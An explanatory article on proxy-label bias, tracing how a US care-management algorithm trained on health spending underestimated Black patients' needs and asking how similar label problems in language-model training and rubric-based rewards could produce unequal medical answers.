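# Proxy-label bias in clinical risk algorithms and equity failures in medical answers from language models

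## Risk scores, labels and medical chatbots

Proxy-label bias is a systematic error that arises when developers train a predictive model on a stand-in for the quantity they want, and the stand-in misses more of that quantity in one group than in another. The best-known medical case is an algorithm that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that it underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted health spending rather than health. Many people now take medical questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which reply in prose, whereas the older algorithm gave a number. How far the 2019 case applies to errors in those replies depends on how developers build the two kinds of system and how patients and doctors use the output.

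### Clinical risk scores

A clinical risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to develop a condition, or how much care the patient will need. A formula calculates it from data such as age, weight, smoking history, past diagnoses and laboratory results. One obstetric calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean section will have a successful vaginal birth next time. It uses her age, body mass index, earlier deliveries and the reason for the caesarean, and its first version also used her race and ethnicity. Coots, Linn and colleagues review it in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, alongside six other algorithms from cancer care, cardiology, kidney medicine and hospital management.

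A risk score usually leads to action when it passes a threshold. For lung cancer, Coots and colleagues use a recommended threshold of 2%, above which people should have a screening scan. A scan takes time and money, and a false alarm can lead to an invasive biopsy, so the threshold should be the risk at which a scan's expected benefit equals its expected downsides. Hospitals use other scores to ration scarce services, such as places in a nurse-led care programme, by ranking patients and starting with those who have the highest scores. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an industry estimate that commercial tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

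### Labels and proxy labels

To build a risk score, a developer collects the records of past patients and picks one recorded quantity, called the label, for the model to predict. The software starts with arbitrary weights on the inputs and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predictions closer to the labels. If the label is a poor measure of what the hospital cares about, training will not correct for that.

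A hospital allocating places in a care programme wants to know each patient's need, meaning how much they would benefit from the care. This can't be observed directly, because it depends on how the same patient would fare both with the programme and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest care needs will benefit most, which turns a causal question into a prediction problem. The developer must still measure care needs from the available records, which contain bills, visits and diagnosis codes. Any of these can serve as a proxy label, which is a label used in place of the quantity actually wanted. Proxy labels are cheap and already on file for millions of people, and they usually track that quantity to some degree.

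Some proxy labels do not involve money. The Framingham Risk Score, an early calculator meant for prevention, estimated the chance that a person without coronary heart disease would develop it. Coots and colleagues note that Black patients had higher rates of heart failure, which the score did not predict, so doctors who used it as a guide to overall cardiovascular risk missed part of that risk. Outside medicine, the standard example is crime. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but the files record who was arrested again. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) uses this gap as its main illustration.

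A proxy label can make predictions systematically wrong for different groups when the difference between the true outcome and the label is correlated with the predictors (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024, *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*). Many writers call this label bias. If the label's errors are random, they tend to cancel out over many patients, so a proxy label need not harm one group in particular. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) traces the more specific term "label choice bias" to the work of Obermeyer and colleagues. This term emphasizes that somebody chose the label and that another may have been available.

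### Calibration by group

Finding such an error takes a definition of what an unbiased score would look like. The one that matters most here is calibration by group: people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Write R for the score, Y for the outcome and E for the average, and read the vertical bar as "among people with". The condition is then

E[Y | R, group A] = E[Y | R, group B]

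The following invented figures show a score that meets the condition at one level and breaks it at another.

| Score (R) | Group | Patients | Patients who fall ill | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 | B | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 60 | A | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 60 | B | 100 | 45 | 45% |

At a score of 20, members of both groups fall ill at the same rate. At 60, members of group B fall ill 1.5 times as often as members of group A. Suppose a clinic treats patients who score 60 or more, and risk in group B rises evenly between the two scores. A member of group B with a 30% risk would then score about 43 and go untreated, while a member of group A with the same risk would be treated.

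Coots and colleagues use data from a national lung screening trial to argue against a simpler test, which is whether the score selects equal shares of each group. At the 2% threshold, the score selected 74% of Black participants, 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants, mainly because the underlying risks differed. Selecting 62% of every group would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with risks as low as 1.2% and refusing scans to Black people with risks up to about 2.6%, some of whom could expect to benefit. Calibration by group avoids this problem because it compares only people with the same score.

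That argument assumes that the outcome Y is recorded equally well for everyone. Fairness studies often have to assume this, and Pfohl et al. (2022), who examine clinical models that allocate care by threshold, state the assumption explicitly. If it is false, a score can pass the test on the recorded outcome but fail it on the true one. Suppose (again with invented figures) that doctors have diagnosed 90% of diabetes cases in group A but only 60% in group B. Among people with a certain score, 18% in each group have a diagnosis, so the score is perfectly calibrated for diagnosis. But the true rate of diabetes among them is 18 ÷ 0.9 = 20% in group A and 18 ÷ 0.6 = 30% in group B.

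*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) found this pattern in real data. Its model used a person's age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed them with diabetes. Compared with a fuller label that also counted cases found by blood tests, the model's scores were too low for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Black patients also go to primary care doctors less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes, which gives doctors fewer chances to diagnose them.

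### Proxy labels are not proxy variables

Writing on algorithmic bias uses the word "proxy" for two things. The first is a proxy variable, an input that gives information about group membership. The usual example is a postcode. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a patient's postcode gives a model good evidence of the patient's race, even if the developer has deleted race from the data. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in a 2020 *Nature* article that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, give the example of a parole algorithm. Even if the developer removes ethnic origin, the data still include the number of previous offences, which can reflect biased policing.

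A proxy variable is an input to the model, while a proxy label is the outcome it is trained to predict. The diabetes example shows why the difference matters, because the model used race as an explicit input and its errors still differed by race. Coots and colleagues treat bias in the label as a separate concern from the long-running dispute over whether doctors should use race in their calculators at all.

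A developer who suspects that the label is biased also has to reconsider the inputs, because the two can interact. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood far more heavily than another. A person's neighbourhood then helps predict rearrest partly because it predicts where the police are, and a model trained on rearrest will rely on it. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* derives the conditions under which leaving out such an input improves predictions of the true outcome while worsening predictions of the recorded one.

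### How developers make a language model

A language model also starts by learning to predict, but it predicts text. A company gathers an enormous collection of writing, including medical articles, forum posts and news stories, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. At this stage, the label is that next token. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage, including one about chest pain, though it may continue a question with more questions.

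The next stage trains the model to answer questions. Developers first train it on example conversations with good replies. Then they have it write several answers to the same question and ask people which is better. They usually use these choices to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. The second model grades the first model's answers, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher grades. The grades can also come from an automated judge, which is another language model and may use a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. The grade has the same role as the label in a risk score, because training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high grade.

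OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes "dedicated training" for the models behind health conversations. To measure progress, the company works with hundreds of physicians who help develop realistic scenarios and rubrics, which cover criteria including accuracy, completeness and whether the answer refers the user to a doctor when necessary.

### How a long-form answer differs from a score

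For someone with a tight chest, a risk calculator might return "7%", while a chatbot returns a long-form answer, meaning a free-text reply of several sentences or more. The reply may include possible causes, a question about whether the pain spreads to the arm, the signs that call for an ambulance and a suggestion to make an appointment this week.

That reply gives no single score, so there is no R to put into the calibration formula. There is also no fixed threshold. A hospital decides in advance that patients above a certain score get a call from a nurse, whereas the chatbot's user reads the reply and decides alone what to do. The closest thing to a decision in the text is its implied recommendation, the action it steers the reader towards, such as emergency care, a clinic visit or self-care. An auditor has to infer this from wording that can be vague. According to Axios' *40 million people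 turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 models became more likely to hedge, to ask follow-up questions and to direct users to a professional when they need one. This may well be good practice, but it makes the recommendation harder to identify.

A long-form answer also makes many claims, and some can be wrong while others are right. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists recognising urgency, asking for context and explaining uncertainty among the things its models should do well. A single overall grade would not show that an answer named the right disease but misjudged the urgency, or that a model gave everyone the same facts but explained them less fully to some people.

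Finally, a conventional risk formula always gives the same number for the same inputs, but a chatbot's answer can vary. A chatbot normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so asking the same question twice will usually produce different wording and sometimes different advice. The noise floor is how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same. It matters for attribute-swap tests, which change only the patient's stated or implied identity and compare the outputs, because a difference between two single answers may be due to chance alone.

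### Who asks, and where

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults said they used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

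Chatbot use varied by income and race. 48% of upper-income adults were users, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, and 35% of Black adults were users, compared with 29% of White adults. Users also differ from the patients scored by a risk algorithm like the 2019 one, who are already enrolled in a health system. Anyone with a phone can question a chatbot, and 22% of adults said they did so because it cost little or nothing.

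Language models give medical answers both in these consumer chatbots and in tools for clinicians, where a doctor or nurse reads the output and can overrule it. Figures for clinicians' use are less precise. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* cites an American Medical Association finding that 66% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, but this covers AI of any kind. The two settings also increasingly overlap. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, points out that many patient portals now show AI-written summaries and risk scores directly to patients, who rarely get help interpreting them.

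In both settings, the 2019 case's usefulness as a precedent depends on whether its cause, audit and repair also apply to language models. The cause applies only if something in a language model's training serves, as spending did, as a target that departs from need by different amounts in different groups. It is unclear whether the audit applies, because the output is prose and there may be no medical record to check it against. As for the repair, a developer who finds a bad label in a risk score can sometimes retrain the model on a better one, but it is less obvious what the better label would be for a language model.

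## How a spending label hid illness in Black patients

Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to choose patients for a care management programme. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments to try to prevent crises that would put them in hospital. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, along with records of what happened to the patients afterwards. Outside researchers can often show that a company's algorithm produces different results for different groups, but they rarely have enough access to explain why.

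### The hospital and its algorithm

The main comparison covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all in primary care at the hospital between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, mostly commercial, and their average age was about 51.

The algorithm used a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. Its developers excluded race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information on each patient and considered whether the programme would help.

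The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but its label was total medical spending in the following year. This was a normal choice. One aim of the programme was to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. The Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well algorithms predicted cost when it evaluated the ten most widely used ones of this type.

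### The audit

The algorithm was good at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients therefore cost 3–4% more than White patients with the same score, which is close to calibration by group. Checking only the cost predictions would have revealed little sign of racial bias.

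Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients' health instead of their costs. Their main measure was the number of active chronic conditions, which medical researchers often use to summarise a person's health. At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more conditions than White patients (4.8 compared with 3.8). The score was therefore calibrated for spending but not for illness.

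A count of conditions treats mild and severe cases alike and misses undiagnosed illness. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with blood pressure readings and laboratory results. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers calculated from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply mortality differences of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

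The care programme could have distorted these comparisons by quickly improving the health of the people it enrolled, which would make high scorers look healthier than the algorithm had predicted. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated a version of the score with no racial gap in health. They took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the increase is better read as a measure of the error than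 as a forecast of what a new algorithm would achieve.

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, spending on Black patients was $1,801 a year lower on average. Matching patients on their specific illnesses as well reduced the gap to $1,144, so over a third of the original gap came from differences in which conditions people had. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

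Average costs and risk scores alone would have hidden this disparity. Black patients in the study had higher average annual costs than White patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher average scores. But they also averaged 1.90 active conditions, compared with 1.20 for White patients, and the difference in spending was too small to match the difference in illness.

The data cannot show exactly why spending was lower. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport or be unable to take time off work. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in the health system. In a trial cited by the study, which randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up considerably more of the recommended preventive care.

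### From lower spending to a higher bar

Suppose hospitals spend $5,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and $4,000 on Black patients, and a model predicts this spending perfectly. If a programme helps everyone with predicted annual spending of $20,000 or more, White patients qualify with four conditions but Black patients need five.

| Chronic conditions | Predicted spending, White patient | Predicted spending, Black patient |
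|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | $12,000 |
| 4 | $20,000 | $16,000 |
| 5 | $25,000 | $20,000 |

A White patient qualifies with four conditions, while a Black patient needs five. More generally, if spending on Black patients is a fraction f of spending on equally ill White patients, a Black patient needs n ÷ f conditions to get the same score as a White patient with n. If f is 0.8, the Black patient needs an extra quarter of a condition when n is 1 and one extra condition when n is 4. Under this assumption, the gap is widest among the sickest patients, from whom the programme selects. A more accurate model of spending would not close the gap, because the model in this example already predicts spending perfectly.

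The real algorithm did not use race as an input, but it did use each patient's costs and procedures from the previous year. Those inputs probably reflected much of the same shortfall.

Adding race to the inputs can worsen the bias. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained spending models on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had published in place of the confidential patient records. In the first model, which did not use race, White patients had higher spending and Black patients had more chronic conditions at the same score. When they added race, spending evened out at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The model could now use race to predict lower spending for Black patients, so it gave them lower scores.

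Including race as an input can also reduce disparities. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, the flawed data was an input, family history, whose under-reporting differed by race. An algorithm without race underestimated the risk of Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the top half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. A developer therefore has to know whether the label is sound before deciding whether to include race.

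### Training on a different label

To test how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and evaluated them on the rest. The models excluded race and differed only in their labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

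| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label measured, but the differences in the first three columns are modest. The model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. But 26.7% of the patients it selected were Black, compared with 14.1% for the cost model. A developer could have defended any of the three labels by the usual measures of accuracy.

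The researchers define label choice bias as the difference between an ideal prediction, which nobody can observe, and the prediction of a model trained on the label that somebody chose. To test for it, they compare two models trained on different labels. If R and R′ are the two scores, and t marks off a high-risk group of similar size for each, the choice of label makes no difference to the group's racial make-up when

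P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

This formula shows that the choice of label has consequences, but not which label is better. Groups can have different shares above a threshold simply because their risks differ, as in the lung screening example. The evidence against the cost label is the earlier finding that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The fix was simple because the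 records already contained better labels, which developers of language models may not have.

### What the doctors changed

Doctors had a chance to correct the algorithm's errors, because they saw information about the patients referred to them and could consider each one for enrolment. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared actual enrolment with a simulation that enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, keeping the real enrolment rate at each level. The simulated group was 18.3% Black. They conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but this may overstate the effect, since the difference between the actual and simulated shares was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). The doctors' choices also did not favour sicker patients in general. Enrolled patients had 3.3% of all active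 chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% in the simulation.

A model using the same information could have raised the Black share of enrolled patients much further. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have made the enrolled group 26.9% Black, and ignoring the original score would have made it 29.2% Black. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on practical matters such as which clinic patients attended and whether they lived in a nursing home.

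### What the audit required

The researchers needed four kinds of information:

- Scores for all patients, including those whom the hospital did not select. Otherwise they could not have found the sicker patients below the threshold.
- The training label, which let them trace the gap in health to the prediction of cost.
- Later outcomes for the same patients that were not simply the label again. They had diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, as well as insurance claims.
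- Each patient's recorded race. The algorithm did not use it, but without it there would have been no groups to compare.

In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and others argue that regulators can audit an algorithm using its scores and some data on the outcome that matters, without seeing how it works. Such an audit would protect trade secrets and catch a bias whatever its cause. In the 2019 case, however, knowing about the spending label led the researchers to the repair.

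### The Algorithmic Bias Playbook

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) turned this audit into a procedure that other organisations could follow. Obermeyer and colleagues developed it from their work with hospitals, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They test for bias by checking calibration by group, with patients' basic needs as the outcome.

The procedure begins with a list of every algorithm in use or in development, including simple rule-based scores that staff might not think of as algorithms. One senior person, called a steward, keeps the list up to date.

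The organisation then screens each algorithm by writing down two things. The ideal target is what the algorithm should predict, given the decision it informs, and the actual target is the label. Even the actual target can be hard to find. In their example, the head of a hospital team explains that a "risk engine" predicts risk, and only the developer's promotional material reveals that it predicts next year's costs. (The Playbook calls a proxy label of this kind a "proxy variable".)

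If the two targets differ, the next step is to draw a graph:

1. Rank patients by score and group them into percentiles or tenths along the horizontal axis.
2. Choose a measure of the ideal target, such as the number of chronic conditions, and plot its average for each group of patients on the vertical axis, with a separate line for each race.
3. If the lines are hard to tell apart, run a statistical test at the score where the decision is made.

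With an unbiased score, the lines for Black and White patients overlap. In the 2019 data, the line for Black patients was higher. Obermeyer and colleagues recommend redrawing the graph with several measures of the ideal target, because no single measure captures health. They also warn against being reassured by a good result on the actual target.

The Playbook recommends first trying to retrain a biased algorithm on a label closer to the ideal target. If no such label exists, the organisation may have to collect new data. One partner organisation wanted to find diabetic patients with high blood sugar, but many people had never had the test, and an algorithm trained on the whole population would in effect treat them as healthy. The partner instead trained a model only on people with test results, used it to make predictions for the others, and planned to send home-testing kits to those at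 highest risk. If nothing works, the Playbook advises that the organisation stop using the algorithm. The final step is to set up regular audits and a way for staff to report concerns.

Obermeyer and colleagues report the same kind of mismatch in many other tools. Algorithms that predict the onset of a disease often use a billing code as the label, and whether a patient gets the code depends partly on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer. Clinics that predict missed appointments count every absence the same way, though some patients choose not to come and others have no way to get there.

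Their emergency department case is the most instructive because it required a different test. Nurses in most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which depends partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one academic medical centre, doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for them in the records. The index caught more of these conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

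Here the team cared more about missed emergencies than about calibration. A quick assessment uses few resources, so seeing someone who turns out to be fine does limited harm, whereas making a critically ill patient wait could be very dangerous. Places in a care programme, by contrast, are scarce, so giving one to someone who does not need it denies it to someone who does.

### Objections

The paper did not name the manufacturer, but journalists identified it as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. According to Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, the company called the conclusions "misleading" but welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost very well. It said hospitals should use the model alongside many other pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. But accurate cost predictions were the source of the problem, and the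 enrolment figures suggest that doctors' knowledge did little to correct it.

In Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, industry analyst Cynthia Burghard noted that the study covered one academic medical centre and asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. The manufacturer's own replication partly answers her question, since it found the gap between scores and illness in national data. But how many patients lost a place because of that gap depends on each hospital's thresholds and on what its doctors do, and the enrolment figures come from only one hospital.

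A deeper objection is that the study's measure of need may also be biased, because diagnoses, like cost, depend on access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues accept the point in the Playbook but argue that their health measures are much less biased than cost.

If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, as *Designing Equitable Algorithms* found for diabetes, then a count of diagnoses understates how sick those patients are, and the true gap is larger than the study reported. Blood tests could overstate the gap, because only people who come in get tested. Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). If they tended to come in only when they were already unwell, their average results would make them look sicker than they usually were. It would be a strange coincidence if errors in opposite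 directions produced the same gap in both measures, so the main finding seems sound even if the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The objection is stronger where auditors have only one measure of health, or none. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased proxy for health, and their method needs at least one such measure to expose a biased one. They leave open how to identify a biased label without one.

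Even if the measure of illness is sound, the sickest patients may not be the ones who should get places in the programme. A patient with six conditions may benefit less from a nurse's calls than a patient with two. The 2019 paper acknowledges that health systems assume sicker patients benefit more, but it does not test this. Testing it would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

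This weakens the 46.5% figure most, because the simulation gave places to patients with more chronic conditions. It does less to justify the cost label. Obermeyer and colleagues note that care programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays. Avoidable costs may therefore be closer to benefit than a count of conditions is, and the model trained on them still selected a group that was 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the model trained on total costs. Patients who have received less care because appointments are hard to get may also benefit more from having someone arrange them.

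### The algorithm since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day after the paper appeared online. Fierce Healthcare reported that the regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study's claims, and wrote that discriminatory results were unlawful in New York even if unintentional. Government Technology identified the product as Impact Pro.

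By then the researchers had begun an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer and hoped to include a better label in a future version. Obermeyer later said in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* that they had created a revised algorithm, which predicts several measures of health need instead of costs. It is unclear how many hospitals have adopted it, or whether any still rely on the old scores.

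Milliman, an actuarial firm, later applied the 2019 definition of bias to two of its own models for Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Both models predict from diagnoses, and the firm found no indication of racial bias. This is some evidence that the problem is avoidable, but the firm was testing its own product. Medicare claims also generally lack laboratory results, so a test based on them could miss illness that no doctor had diagnosed.

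*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same choice between cost and health labels to test AEquity, a method that looks for biased labels by measuring how easily a model learns them for each group. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, to identify the least biased of the three labels. A hospital could use a method like this to find biased labels before it builds an algorithm and patients miss out on care.

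Hospitals increasingly decide for themselves whether to make such checks. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that they are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unfair results, while the US government is narrowing its requirements. He offers hospital leaders a checklist for auditing a product before buying it and model clauses for vendor contracts.

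## Proxy labels in the training of language models

The 2019 algorithm had a single label, next year's spending. A language model goes through several rounds of training, each with a different target, and developers then choose between versions by their test scores. Any of these targets could act as a proxy label. The table lists what developers want at each stage, what they record instead, and how the gap between the two might differ by group. Researchers have measured only some of these group differences.

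| Stage | Wanted | Recorded instead | How the gap could differ by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | True and useful statements about health | The next token in existing writing | Doctors treated some groups less, or described them less carefully |
| Tuning on preferences | Benefit to the patient | A rater's choice between two answers | Raters may understand some patients' situations better than others |
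| Rewards from rubrics | Benefit to the patient | Points for meeting physicians' criteria | The criteria may assume one country's medicine or one kind of patient |
| Choosing versions by benchmark | Good answers for everyone who will ask | An average score on a fixed set of conversations | Small groups hardly affect the average |

### Predicting existing text

In the first round of training, a model is penalized −log p for each token, where p is the probability it gave that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose (with invented figures) that the text includes notes on 100 men and 100 women with the same chest pain, and that doctors referred 60 of the men and 40 of the women to a heart specialist. A model that learns these notes perfectly will give a referral a probability of 60% for men and 40% for women. It has learned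 whom doctors referred, who may not be the patients who needed a referral. As with predictions of spending, greater accuracy would preserve the gap.

This is the closest parallel to the 2019 case at this stage, but it is an inference that assumes developers train on enough clinical notes for models to learn the pattern. Hospital notes are mostly confidential, and OpenAI says it does not train its foundation models on the medical records that users connect to ChatGPT. Textbooks and health websites could carry a similar pattern less directly, because their descriptions of a disease's typical symptoms depend on which patients doctors diagnosed. It is unclear how much of these patterns would remain after the later rounds of training.

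*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) measured how well nine base models, which have only learned to predict text, predicted the same reasoning problems in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE). All nine predicted the AAVE versions less well. Their average prediction loss was about 0.56 higher per token, which means they typically gave the next token only about 57% as much probability (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57).

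Yang also calculated how each text would change a model that trained on it. On a scale where 1 means identical changes, the changes from two versions of the same problem in different dialects had a similarity of 0.35, while those from two unrelated problems in standard English had a similarity of 0.57. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as switching dialect (0.36). The tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, tends to split dialect text into more pieces, but it is unclear whether this causes the difference. When Yang made nine chat models read the problems one character at a time, the gap in accuracy between dialects widened in five of them and narrowed in four.

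These differences do not show that the label was bad. The 2019 algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients, and the fault lay in what spending left out. Yang's models predict one group's writing less well, and they might do so even if every sentence in their training text described that group's health correctly. Such a model could misread a patient's question, but the fault would lie in how it interpreted the input, not in the target it was trained to predict. The problems also covered mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, not medicine.

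### Tuning on raters' preferences

The next target is a rater's choice between two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and its grade for an answer is the reward. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes the reward as a proxy for qualities like helpfulness and safety, and notes that the raters are typically crowd workers. These raters never learn whether a patient followed the advice or got better. A rater might prefer a calm, confident answer about a headache to one that urges a hospital visit, even if the second would have helped the patient more.

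Using rater approval as a proxy for patient benefit becomes label choice bias if the gap between the two is larger for some patients than for others. Raters who do not know a dialect might underestimate the severity of symptoms described in it. Raters who can easily see a doctor might approve of the answer "see your doctor" regardless of who is asking. Both mechanisms are plausible but inferred.

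Yang tested ten finished reward models from three developers. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a problem in standard English and once after the same problem in African American Vernacular English. If only the meaning mattered, the two scores would be equal on average, but they differed significantly in eight of the ten models. Averaged across the models, rewards were 0.43 higher after standard English on algorithm problems, but higher after the dialect on logic problems (by 0.08) and planning problems (by 0.14). The effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

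Spending was lower on average for Black patients than for equally ill White patients, so the errors from using it as a proxy for illness added up. Errors that change direction between subjects may partly cancel out, and Yang's results don't show which direction they would take on medical questions.

It is also unclear whether a difference of this kind affects training at all. Reward models usually assume that

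P(rater prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for two answers to the same question. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. These invented figures show two ways in which a reward model could treat a dialect differently.

| Question in | Reward for good answer | Reward for poor answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
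| Dialect, model X | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dialect, model Y | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Model X gives lower rewards to every answer that follows a dialect question, but it still scores the good answer above the poor one by the same margin, so training should have the same effect as before. Model Y gives the good and poor answers to a dialect question nearly the same reward, so people who write in the dialect could get worse answers. Yang's test compares only the rewards for the correct answer, so it would find the same gap of 0.5 for both models. The study therefore shows that dialect affects the rewards, but not that training on those rewards makes language models serve dialect speakers less well.

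### Rewards from physicians' rubrics

Physicians can write the rubrics for health questions. The best-known collection is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote its criteria, and a language model generated most of the conversations. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

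Each criterion concerns accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something desirable and as low as −10 if it describes something undesirable. An automated judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of the points for those criteria divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending the user to emergency care, 6 for explaining why and 4 for asking about other symptoms, but deducts 8 for recommending a home remedy. An answer that sends the user to emergency care and explains why, but also recommends a home remedy and doesn't ask about other symptoms, scores (10 + 6 − 8) ÷ 20 = 40%.

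A rubric score is in some ways a much better target than spending, because physicians write the criteria with good care in mind, including when someone should go to hospital. This makes it closer to the health-based labels that reduced the 2019 bias than to the cost label that caused it. But the score is still a proxy for benefit, and it can measure benefit poorly when the physicians' assumptions do not fit the patient.

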